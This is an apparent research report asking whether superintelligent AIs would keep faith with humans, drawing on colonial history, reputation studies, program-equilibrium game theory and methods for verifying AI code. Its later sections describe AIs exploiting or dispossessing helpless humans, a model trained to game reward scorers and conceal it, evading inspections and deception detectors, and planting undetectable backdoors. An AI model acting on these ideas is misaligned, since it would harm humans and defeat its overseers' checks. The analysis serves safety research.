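In 1950 the Martinican writer Aimé Césaire argued that Nazism had applied to Europeans the methods that Europe had long reserved for colonised peoples. If he was right, Europeans who ignored colonial killings may have missed a warning that they were less safe from such violence than they assumed. But historians still dispute how directly Germany's colonial wars led to its later crimes, and Britain and France had brutal colonial records without trying to exterminate their neighbours.

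### Tasmania

Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Spain made the Aztec royal family into nobles, the British left some Indian princes in place, and an adviser to the Mongols persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead of turning northern China into pasture. But these conquerors spared people because they could help govern or pay taxes, not because other powers were watching. A superintelligence would not have those reasons to spare humans who had nothing to offer it.

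Tasmania is the hardest case for Assadi. British settlers took the whole island in the early nineteenth century and exiled most of the surviving inhabitants to Flinders Island, where many died. He accepts that this may have been rational for the settlers, because they had far better technology, the two sides shared no system of property, and there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last reason is doubtful, since a government agent persuaded many Tasmanians to surrender in the early 1830s, and in 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had kept their side of an agreement.

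Britain's colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned in 1830 that wiping out the Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave "an indelible stain" on the government's character. He worried about reputation, but no foreign power punished Britain for what happened to them. The Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants, though none of their original languages survived intact.

### What research on states' reputations has found

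Political scientists disagree about how much states learn from one another's past conduct. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances but its firmness to its character, so a state that backs down would not gain a reputation for weakness among its adversaries. Daryl Press (2005) examined how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American leaders judged the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He found that they looked at an opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute, and he found no evidence that they relied on whether it had backed down before.

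Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that past conduct may have shaped these judgements before the crisis began. Argentina's leaders decided that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands partly because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. After invading in 1982, they simply said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only their discussions during the crisis would find no evidence that Britain's reputation had influenced them.

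Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether countries that give in face more challenges, using a database of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had given in without fighting, and reduced the weight of that retreat by a tenth each year. After allowing for military strength, geography, alliances and how many disputes a country got into, they found that a country that had given in the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given in for ten years. When they left out the country that had won the concession, the increase fell from over 100% to about 60%, so uninvolved states also drew conclusions from the retreat, but weaker ones.

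The subject of the dispute mattered even more. A country that had given in over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Giving in over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Mark Crescenzi's 2007 statistical work similarly suggests that states learn from others' conflicts with third parties, mainly when the situations are connected. His later chapter, *How Reputation Matters in International Relations*, gives the example of Tsar Alexander, who saw how Napoleon treated other states and anticipated his 1812 invasion of Russia.

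These studies mostly measure resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, and kindness need not earn a state a reputation for it. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, argues that leaders can also earn a reputation for resolve through what they do at home. Soviet officials were reportedly impressed when Ronald Reagan fired thousands of striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Rival AIs might likewise see harshness toward humans as a sign of strength. However, *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that countries that honour their alliances are more popular as partners and get better terms.

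The statistical studies of disputes cover only conflicts between states. For years before 1920, the standard list of states used in such databases includes only those that had at least 500,000 people and received diplomats from both Britain and France. The Cherokee do not qualify, so a broken treaty with them could not count against the United States in these statistics.

Downs and Jones come closest to explaining why betraying weaker peoples might not have made other governments trust a state less. They argue that a state has several reputations, one for each kind of agreement. If a teenager you have known for years botches your website, you stop trusting his programming but still let him look after your house. In their theory, a breach should lower trust only in those of the state's agreements that similar problems could disrupt and that it values no more than the one it broke.

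Suppose that a superintelligence gains 1 unit a year from its agreement with humans and 100 from its agreement with a peer. Keeping either agreement uses up between 0 and 10 units, depending on the year. If the AI keeps an agreement only when it gains more than it uses up, it will break its word to humans in most years and never to the peer. The peer can safely trust it however often it betrays humans, but a weaker AI whose cooperation is also worth only 1 unit should be alarmed. Downs and Jones therefore expect reputation to protect powerful states best, at least in agreements such as trade deals, where a state can withhold the benefits from particular partners.

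### What carries over to AIs

This reasoning does not depend on human psychology. Any agents that want to predict another agent will give more weight to how it treated parties like them, and less to how it treated parties it had little reason to please. AIs that expected to become weak or obsolete would have the most to learn from the fate of humans, as the other Native nations had the most to learn from the fate of the Cherokee. Like those nations, the AIs might understand the danger and be unable to do much about it.

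The Berlin Act suggests a more useful arrangement, in which several AIs promise one another to leave humans alone. An AI that harmed humans would then be breaking its word to peers who could retaliate. But the AIs would still need a reason to make the promise and enforce it. In the Congo, merchants wanted access to trade, and the public was horrified by what it read and saw. If humans produced nothing that AIs wanted, there would be no trade to protect, and sympathy would be the only one of these motives left. AIs might acquire some sympathy from their training, but then they would have a reason to protect humans regardless of whether betraying them made an AI seem untrustworthy.

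Colonial history may be too pessimistic a guide in one respect. Most of the governments that might have punished the United States or Germany had done similar things themselves, which gave them a reason to stay silent. An AI that had kept its promises to its makers would not have that reason, and it could gain by contrasting itself with a rival that had not.

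## If AIs can read one another's code, does past conduct still matter?

The character argument matters less if AIs can predict one another without relying on past conduct. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI wondering whether another AI would steal from it might be able to "inspect its mind and check".

In the ideal case, each AI can read everything that determines what the other will do. Real superintelligences might not be able to do this, but game theorists have studied the ideal case since the 1980s, using simple programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

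In this game, staying silent counts as cooperating and informing counts as defecting. If each prisoner scores one point for every year less than four that he serves, the earlier sentences become these scores:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

In a single round, as explained earlier, both players would normally defect.

### Programs that read programs

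In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes a version of the game in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. Tennenholtz's example program compares its own code with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, each scores 2. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects, and could score at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the others. The players cooperate even though they have never interacted before and don't expect to again.

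But the arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy plays. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two superintelligences with separate origins would almost certainly have different code, so they would need a better method.

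### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written. Their *FairBot* searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It searches in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs once the programs are encoded as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true things about programs, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

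The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They could consistently both cooperate, but it seems they could also both find no proof and defect.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Let □*P* mean "Peano Arithmetic can prove *P*". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic can prove □*P* → *P*, or "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. So Peano Arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove □*P* → *P* only when it can also prove *P*.

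The usual proof relies on a sentence *S* that refers to itself. *S* states: "If *S* is provable, then *P* is true."

1. Suppose *S* is provable. Peano Arithmetic can then also prove that *S* is provable, by checking the proof. Together with *S*, this gives a proof of *P*. So if *S* is provable, *P* is provable.
2. The theorem assumes a proof that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Combined with step 1, this shows that if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
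3. That is exactly what *S* states, so *S* now has a proof.
4. Since *S* is provable, step 2 shows that *P* is true, which completes a proof of *P*.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can prove each part separately. By step 1, both FairBots would then cooperate. So □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
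3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove "*A* and *B*".

Both FairBots therefore find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The result depends only on what the programs do, so it also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

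A small change to the rule reverses the outcome. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule seems more trusting than FairBot's. The reason is the same argument as above, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Each CupodBot searches for a proof that the other will defect, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. When CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proofs, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects. This last result was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

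None of these programs uses the other program's past conduct. FairBot would cooperate with a program that had betrayed every previous partner if that program's present code guaranteed cooperation with FairBot, and would defect without that guarantee, even against a program with a spotless record.

### PrudentBot and the helpless

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates in return and both score 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because FairBot could have scored 3 by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and scores 3, while CooperateBot scores 0.

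FairBot passes because it would never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so would defect against it. To prove this, PrudentBot needs the axioms of Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot and FairBot must also prove that they will cooperate with each other, and Löb's theorem guarantees this, as it did for two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

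This is bad news for humans. FairBot can read all of PrudentBot's code, including the part that makes it exploit CooperateBot, and it cooperates anyway because that part doesn't affect FairBot. PrudentBot is a selective deal-keeper and its code shows this completely, yet it loses nothing with FairBot or other PrudentBots. In the earlier model with three types of deal-keeper, betraying humans reduced a peer's trust because the peer could not tell a selective deal-keeper from a betrayer, but with perfect inspection it can.

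Humans may be in CooperateBot's position even though they don't cooperate with everyone. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep its word only if humans would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. If humans can't tell whether an AI will keep its word, their choice to release it can't depend on whether it will, so the AI loses nothing by defecting.

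Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of a common cold. The sick person could stay at home, or go out and infect friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a major outbreak. It almost certainly won't, so it is like CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would differ if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if the host cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends. Similarly, humans would be safer if they could make their cooperation depend on what an AI was going to do, or if the AI valued them, whether or not other AIs were watching.

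An audience could still help, because programs can check how others treat third parties. PrudentBot has to do this to exploit CooperateBot safely. CooperateBot and FairBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it can't tell them apart by how they treat it. Barasz and colleagues proved that this limit applies to a broad class of programs that act on such proofs. If one of these programs checks only how others treat it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how its opponent would treat DefectBot. A program could just as easily check how its opponent would treat CooperateBot.

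### A program that protects CooperateBot

*GuardBot*, an example invented for this report, cooperates only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with both GuardBot and CooperateBot.

CooperateBot passes this test because it provably cooperates with everyone. GuardBot therefore provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so GuardBots pass each other's test of how they treat CooperateBot. When two GuardBots meet, each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. That gives □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, as with two FairBots, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate. FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so the same argument shows that GuardBot and FairBot cooperate.

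PrudentBot fails GuardBot's test. It defects against CooperateBot, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove anything false about it, so GuardBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot. GuardBot therefore defects against PrudentBot. Since GuardBot won't cooperate, PrudentBot can't prove that it will, so PrudentBot defects as well.

The table gives the score of the program on the left against each opponent.

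| | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GuardBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains a point whenever it meets CooperateBot and loses a point whenever it meets GuardBot. If every game had the same stakes, PrudentBot would gain overall by exploiting helpless CooperateBots whenever they outnumbered GuardBots. But a superintelligence would probably have much more at stake with its peers than with humans. In an earlier example, sparing humans took one billionth of an AI's resources, and its peers' trust was worth one thousandth. If its peers' cooperation is also worth one thousandth, the AI would gain by wronging humans only if the chance that a peer was a GuardBot was below one in a million.

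So inspection lets peers enforce decent treatment of humans but gives them no motive to do so. In the table, GuardBot never scores higher than FairBot, and it scores lower against PrudentBot. An AI that cared only about its score, and thought it might meet a PrudentBot, would choose FairBot. FairBot treats CooperateBot well but does nothing to discourage other AIs from exploiting it. An AI would need another motive to choose GuardBot, such as concern for humans. Or it might expect to become as helpless as CooperateBot one day and want GuardBots to be common by then, which would be a version of the precedent argument.

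An AI that could act first might lose nothing by enforcement. Suppose it published GuardBot's code and could not change it afterwards. Unless other AIs had a lot to gain from exploiting humans, they would then do better to submit FairBot than PrudentBot, and GuardBot would get everyone's cooperation. But an AI that published PrudentBot first would put the same pressure on others not to submit GuardBot.

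GuardBot also has a loophole, because it tests only what a program would do, not what it has done. An AI could take everything from humans, then rewrite itself to cooperate with CooperateBot and pass the test. If no humans were left, it would never have to give anything up to honour its new code. To prevent this, peers would have to refuse to cooperate with any AI that had wronged humans, whatever its present code. Past conduct would then matter because peers had chosen to penalise it, even though they didn't need it to predict behaviour. They would also have to find out what had happened, which could be hard if an AI that can rewrite its code can also alter its memories.

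### Simulating instead of proving

Yudkowsky and Soares use formal proofs as a stand-in for reasoning in general and don't expect real AIs to rely on them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

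Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with randomness. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, without looking at its opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies the result. When two copies play each other, every level of simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain lasts about 100 levels on average, and each level then copies the cooperation of the one below it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with versions of FairBot that use proofs.

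Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program ignores how its opponent treats anyone else. Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, study TitForTatBot, which has no previous round to copy despite its name. It cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. It therefore responds only to how its opponent would treat the helpless, much as the character argument expects peers to do.

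That makes TitForTatBot easy to exploit. Another program, OBot, cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition, so OBot cooperates with it, which leads TitForTatBot to cooperate with OBot. But OBot defects against TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot would defect against DefectBot. So how a program treats the helpless is an unreliable guide to how it treats others, even when everyone can see exactly what it would do. This is why GuardBot also checks how the other program will treat GuardBot.

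### Why theory doesn't choose an outcome

Two GuardBots are in equilibrium, and so are two PrudentBots, because no program can score more than 2 against an opponent that never cooperates with a defector. According to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, FairBot and PrudentBot are also in equilibrium, and they could not both do better even if they changed their programs together. The programs cooperate with each other in all three cases, but CooperateBot does well only in the case with two GuardBots.

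Tennenholtz proved that such games have many more equilibria. Each player has a guaranteed minimum, the lowest score the others can hold it to if they all act against it. Any achievable combination of scores that gives each player at least its minimum is the result of some program equilibrium. In that equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which specifies what each player should do and how to punish any player who submits a different program.

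In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the guaranteed minimum is 1. Suppose the shared program has one player always cooperate while the other defects half the time. Their average scores are 1 and 2.5. This is very unequal, but the first player can't do better, because submitting any other program would make the second defect every time.

Suppose humans are a third player in a game with two superintelligences. If both AIs acted against them, humans would presumably end up with nothing, so their guaranteed minimum is zero. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which the AIs respect humans and punish each other for any breach, but also one in which they divide up everything humans own and punish any AI that refuses to take part.

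Barasz and colleagues show that no program is best against every opponent, so we can't choose between equilibria by finding the best program. For any program, someone could write another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Programs can reward or punish any feature of each other's code, however arbitrary. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally. GuardBot also gives up points to influence how others treat a third party, which is a reason to doubt that it would arise either. But it seems more likely than TrollBot, because some agents do care about the weak and hardly anyone has a reason to reward kindness to DefectBot.

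Another approach is to see which programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria among eight programs, including CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, OBot and a FairBot with limited proofs. They found 21 basic equilibria in three groups. Both programs cooperated all the time in the first group, about 61% of the time in the second, and never in the third. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher scores became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. In most of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside FairBot, while the programs that exploited CooperateBot died out.

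This is encouraging for the helpless, but the outcome depends on which programs take part, and PrudentBot was not included. EBot, the closest program to it, also exploits CooperateBot. EBot cooperated with FairBot, but FairBot defected because Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it could not find a short enough proof of EBot's cooperation. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

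### Experiments with language models

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally with them or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy implied in each case, and two other models later agreed with more than 96% of its decisions.

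Three of the nine strategies are especially relevant to humans. Generous always shares. Chivalry treats others as they would treat Generous, which is TitForTatBot's rule written in English. Cooperation Coalition shares with cooperative players but takes from Generous, because sharing with everyone makes selfishness more profitable. Chivalry and Cooperation Coalition both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but they take from each other because they treat Generous differently.

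With the payoffs Glass used, a strategy lost about five times as much when one Chivalry player refused to share with it as it gained by taking from one Generous player. A strategy that exploited Generous players therefore came out ahead only if they outnumbered Chivalry players by more than about five to one.

Glass then calculated how the mix of strategies would change if successful ones became more common. When success counted for a lot, the mix settled into one of two stable outcomes. From about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes, Cooperation Coalition prospered and Generous nearly disappeared. From the other 20%, Chivalry prospered and Generous made up about a sixth of the population. In both outcomes the main surviving strategies shared with each other, so an observer could not tell from their cooperation how they would treat a generous outsider.

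Even altruism did not reliably help Generous. The outcome that protected it disappeared once about 11% of the strategies' authors cared only about everyone's total welfare. Total welfare was almost the same in both outcomes, so these authors had little reason to favour the one in which Generous survived. These results come from nine documents that a model interpreted, not from strategies that models chose for themselves, and a different set of documents could have led to different outcomes.

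*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on reading and writing programs. The models first read 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. This is close to GuardBot's test of how others treat CooperateBot. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive titles were hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. o4-mini is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

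Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own.

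The game determined which agents would prevail in the long run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match. After that they relied more on what had already happened, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Past conduct can therefore still be useful to agents that can read code, if it is easier to work with. But these agents were responding to how an opponent had treated them. AIs that relied on past conduct in the same way would learn more from how a superintelligence had treated other AIs than from how it had treated humans.

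## Could superintelligences really verify one another's code and values?

The programs that read each other's code before a Prisoner's Dilemma had an easy task. The rules guaranteed that each program saw the code its opponent would run, the code was short enough to prove things about, and nobody could change it before play. Two superintelligences would have to arrange all this themselves. To rely on inspection alone, an AI would need to establish four things about a peer:

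1. The code it shows is the code it runs.
2. This code will lead it to deal fairly.
3. The code contains no hidden behaviour.
4. The peer will not change the code later.

If inspection leaves doubt about any of these, the peer's treatment of humans may still be useful evidence.

### Proving which code is running

An AI that planned to cheat could show its peer a trustworthy model and run a different one. *Hardware attestation* is one way to catch this. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside a chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. Changing any part of the program would change the fingerprint. The peer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it inspected.

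Attestation takes little extra computing. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip, the slowdown was below 7% for typical language-model queries. But the peer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever looks after the manufacturer's keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attestation offers limited protection against physical attacks and that current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated one such attack, called TEE.fail. Using equipment worth less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including attestation keys. A superintelligence would own its servers, so it would have the physical access such attacks require, and it might also own the factory that makes the chips.

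Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The AI publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the chip's fingerprint. It then attaches a proof to each answer showing that the committed weights produced it. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. You can check this by multiplying *C* by a random list of numbers, then multiplying *B* by the same list and *A* by the result. The two answers match if *C* is right and almost certainly differ if it is wrong. Similarly, proof systems turn a model's whole calculation into equations and test them at random points. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the weights.

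Until recently, such proofs were extremely slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token, a word or part of a word, from a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster zero-knowledge system. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters. Each proof takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving still takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally.

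*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system, which can prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. The system checks every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve checks only one by default. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from one run to the next. Solberg's version produced the same next token as the original model 86% of the time. A peer would therefore have to inspect the whole-number version and insist that the AI use it.

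Other systems save work by checking only samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks values along a path through the network. It commits to a calculation in about 6 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove the same calculation. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) samples parts of the original model's calculation, so it doesn't need a whole-number version. At Song's default settings, however, just under half of the computation could be wrong and the proof would still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

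If proofs had a 72-fold overhead, a superintelligence that proved its every thought would have less than 2% of its computing power left for thinking. It could instead prove only its important decisions. But even a perfect proof shows only that a certain model produced a certain output, not that the model that signed a treaty also controls the AI's factories and weapons.

### Working out what a mind will do

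Even if the peer has the right weights, they are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so reading them is nothing like reading FairBot's code. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out what these numbers do.

Researchers have had some success finding hidden goals in AI models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. However, the successful teams knew they were looking for something suspicious, and a superintelligence inspecting a peer might not get to see the real training data.

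Also in 2025, Apollo Research trained a simple detector to spot deception from the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary answers by mistake, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the tests. Llama had not learned to evade the detector, but an AI that expected an inspection might.

These methods work best when inspectors know what to look for. Showing that a model has no bad goals at all is much harder. That same year, other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The 2026 classifiers described earlier could often tell test prompts from ordinary ones, but the results did not show whether the difference affects what models do.

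A peer could also skip the explanation and see what the AI does. In his interview with Filan, Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would defraud him. A peer with a copy of an AI's weights could run that test on the AI. But an AI that would cheat in one situation out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through a thousand random scenarios without cheating. An AI that could recognise a simulation might get through all of them.

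Superintelligences would be far better inspectors than people are, but they would also be inspecting far more complicated minds, possibly as complicated as their own. Nobody knows whether their ability to inspect minds would improve faster than the minds became harder to inspect.

### Ruling out hidden behaviour

A result in cryptography suggests that some hidden behaviour may be impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount.

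In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model and produces a key. The other uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger.

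Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any model, assuming digital signatures are secure. The altered model changes its answer when the small details of an input contain a valid signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Inspectors who can only query the model therefore can't detect this version of the backdoor, but someone who could read its code might notice the part that checks signatures.

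They also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from inspectors who can see the weights and the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The company secretly draws numbers that only look random, then follows the rest of the method honestly. To spot the difference, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof applies to two simple kinds of network, not to the large models behind chatbots.

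Later researchers have tried to cover more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only after a cryptographic technique has scrambled them so nobody can understand how they work. A peer could refuse to deal with any AI that had scrambled itself.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can be hidden in some deeper networks without scrambling the networks. Each network must start with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or squeeze distances too much. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell whether such a network had a backdoor. This is especially relevant to superintelligences, which might solve problems that defeat human cryptographers.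 However, the backdoor only lets its owner find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such inputs too, but could barely tell whether anyone had planned them.

The ways someone can plant a hidden backdoor are also limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the secret trigger from labelled examples, an inspector with as many examples can learn it too, by repeating the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. But the inspector needs examples of the trigger, which a treacherous AI would not supply. The result also does not apply to an attacker who can edit the weights directly, as an AI that can rewrite itself could.

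The theorems concern particular networks whose answers change when someone uses a key, so they don't prove that a superintelligence could hide a plan to betray its peers. But a treacherous AI might need little more than a similar backdoor, which would let it keep every agreement until it received a certain message. It would have to keep the key where inspectors couldn't find it, perhaps with an accomplice. Honest AIs would suffer too, because they couldn't prove that they had no backdoor and might not even know whether their makers had planted one.

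Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make backdoors harmless without finding them. Adding random noise to every input can stop a trigger from working, unless the attacker planned for the noise. Extra training might damage a backdoor, but the signature-based version can survive it. A more thorough solution is for the trainer to prove that it trained the model correctly and used random numbers it could not choose alone. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for language models. For a 512-token challenge, its proving time rose from about 16 seconds for a small model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters. However, an AI that already existed could not go back and replace the random numbers used to train it.

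### Preventing later changes

Commitments can also show whether an AI has changed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers rules that rival governments might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model, without revealing the model, and could use only approved systems. Superintelligences could adopt similar rules and demand proof that an approved version had made each important decision.

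This would reveal some changes but not prevent them. An AI that became strong enough to ignore its peers could stop sending proofs. It might also run an unregistered copy or secretly build a successor to break the agreement for it. The same weights can behave differently with different instructions or memories, which is one reason Song's system commits to hidden prompts as well as weights.

An AI could promise never to change, but then it could not learn or fix its mistakes. More likely, its peers would approve each update. They would have to repeat the inspection every time, and an AI that improved quickly might soon be beyond their ability to inspect.

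### Building a mind that others can trust

In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They don't assume that superintelligences will have minds as hard to read as today's models. They also suggest that two AIs could jointly build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. They admit that this may be a lot of trouble but think it could still be worthwhile, because AIs that can guarantee their promises can make many deals that others cannot.

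Assadi is more doubtful. He objects that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves", more like brains than formally verifiable software. Researchers found a small example when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

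Redesign could overcome this problem, because the new mind need not be a neural network of the same kind. But an AI that doesn't understand its own values would struggle to copy them into a more readable mind, and it might hesitate to hand over its power to a successor that wanted something slightly different. Its peers would also need proof that the old mind had given up control.

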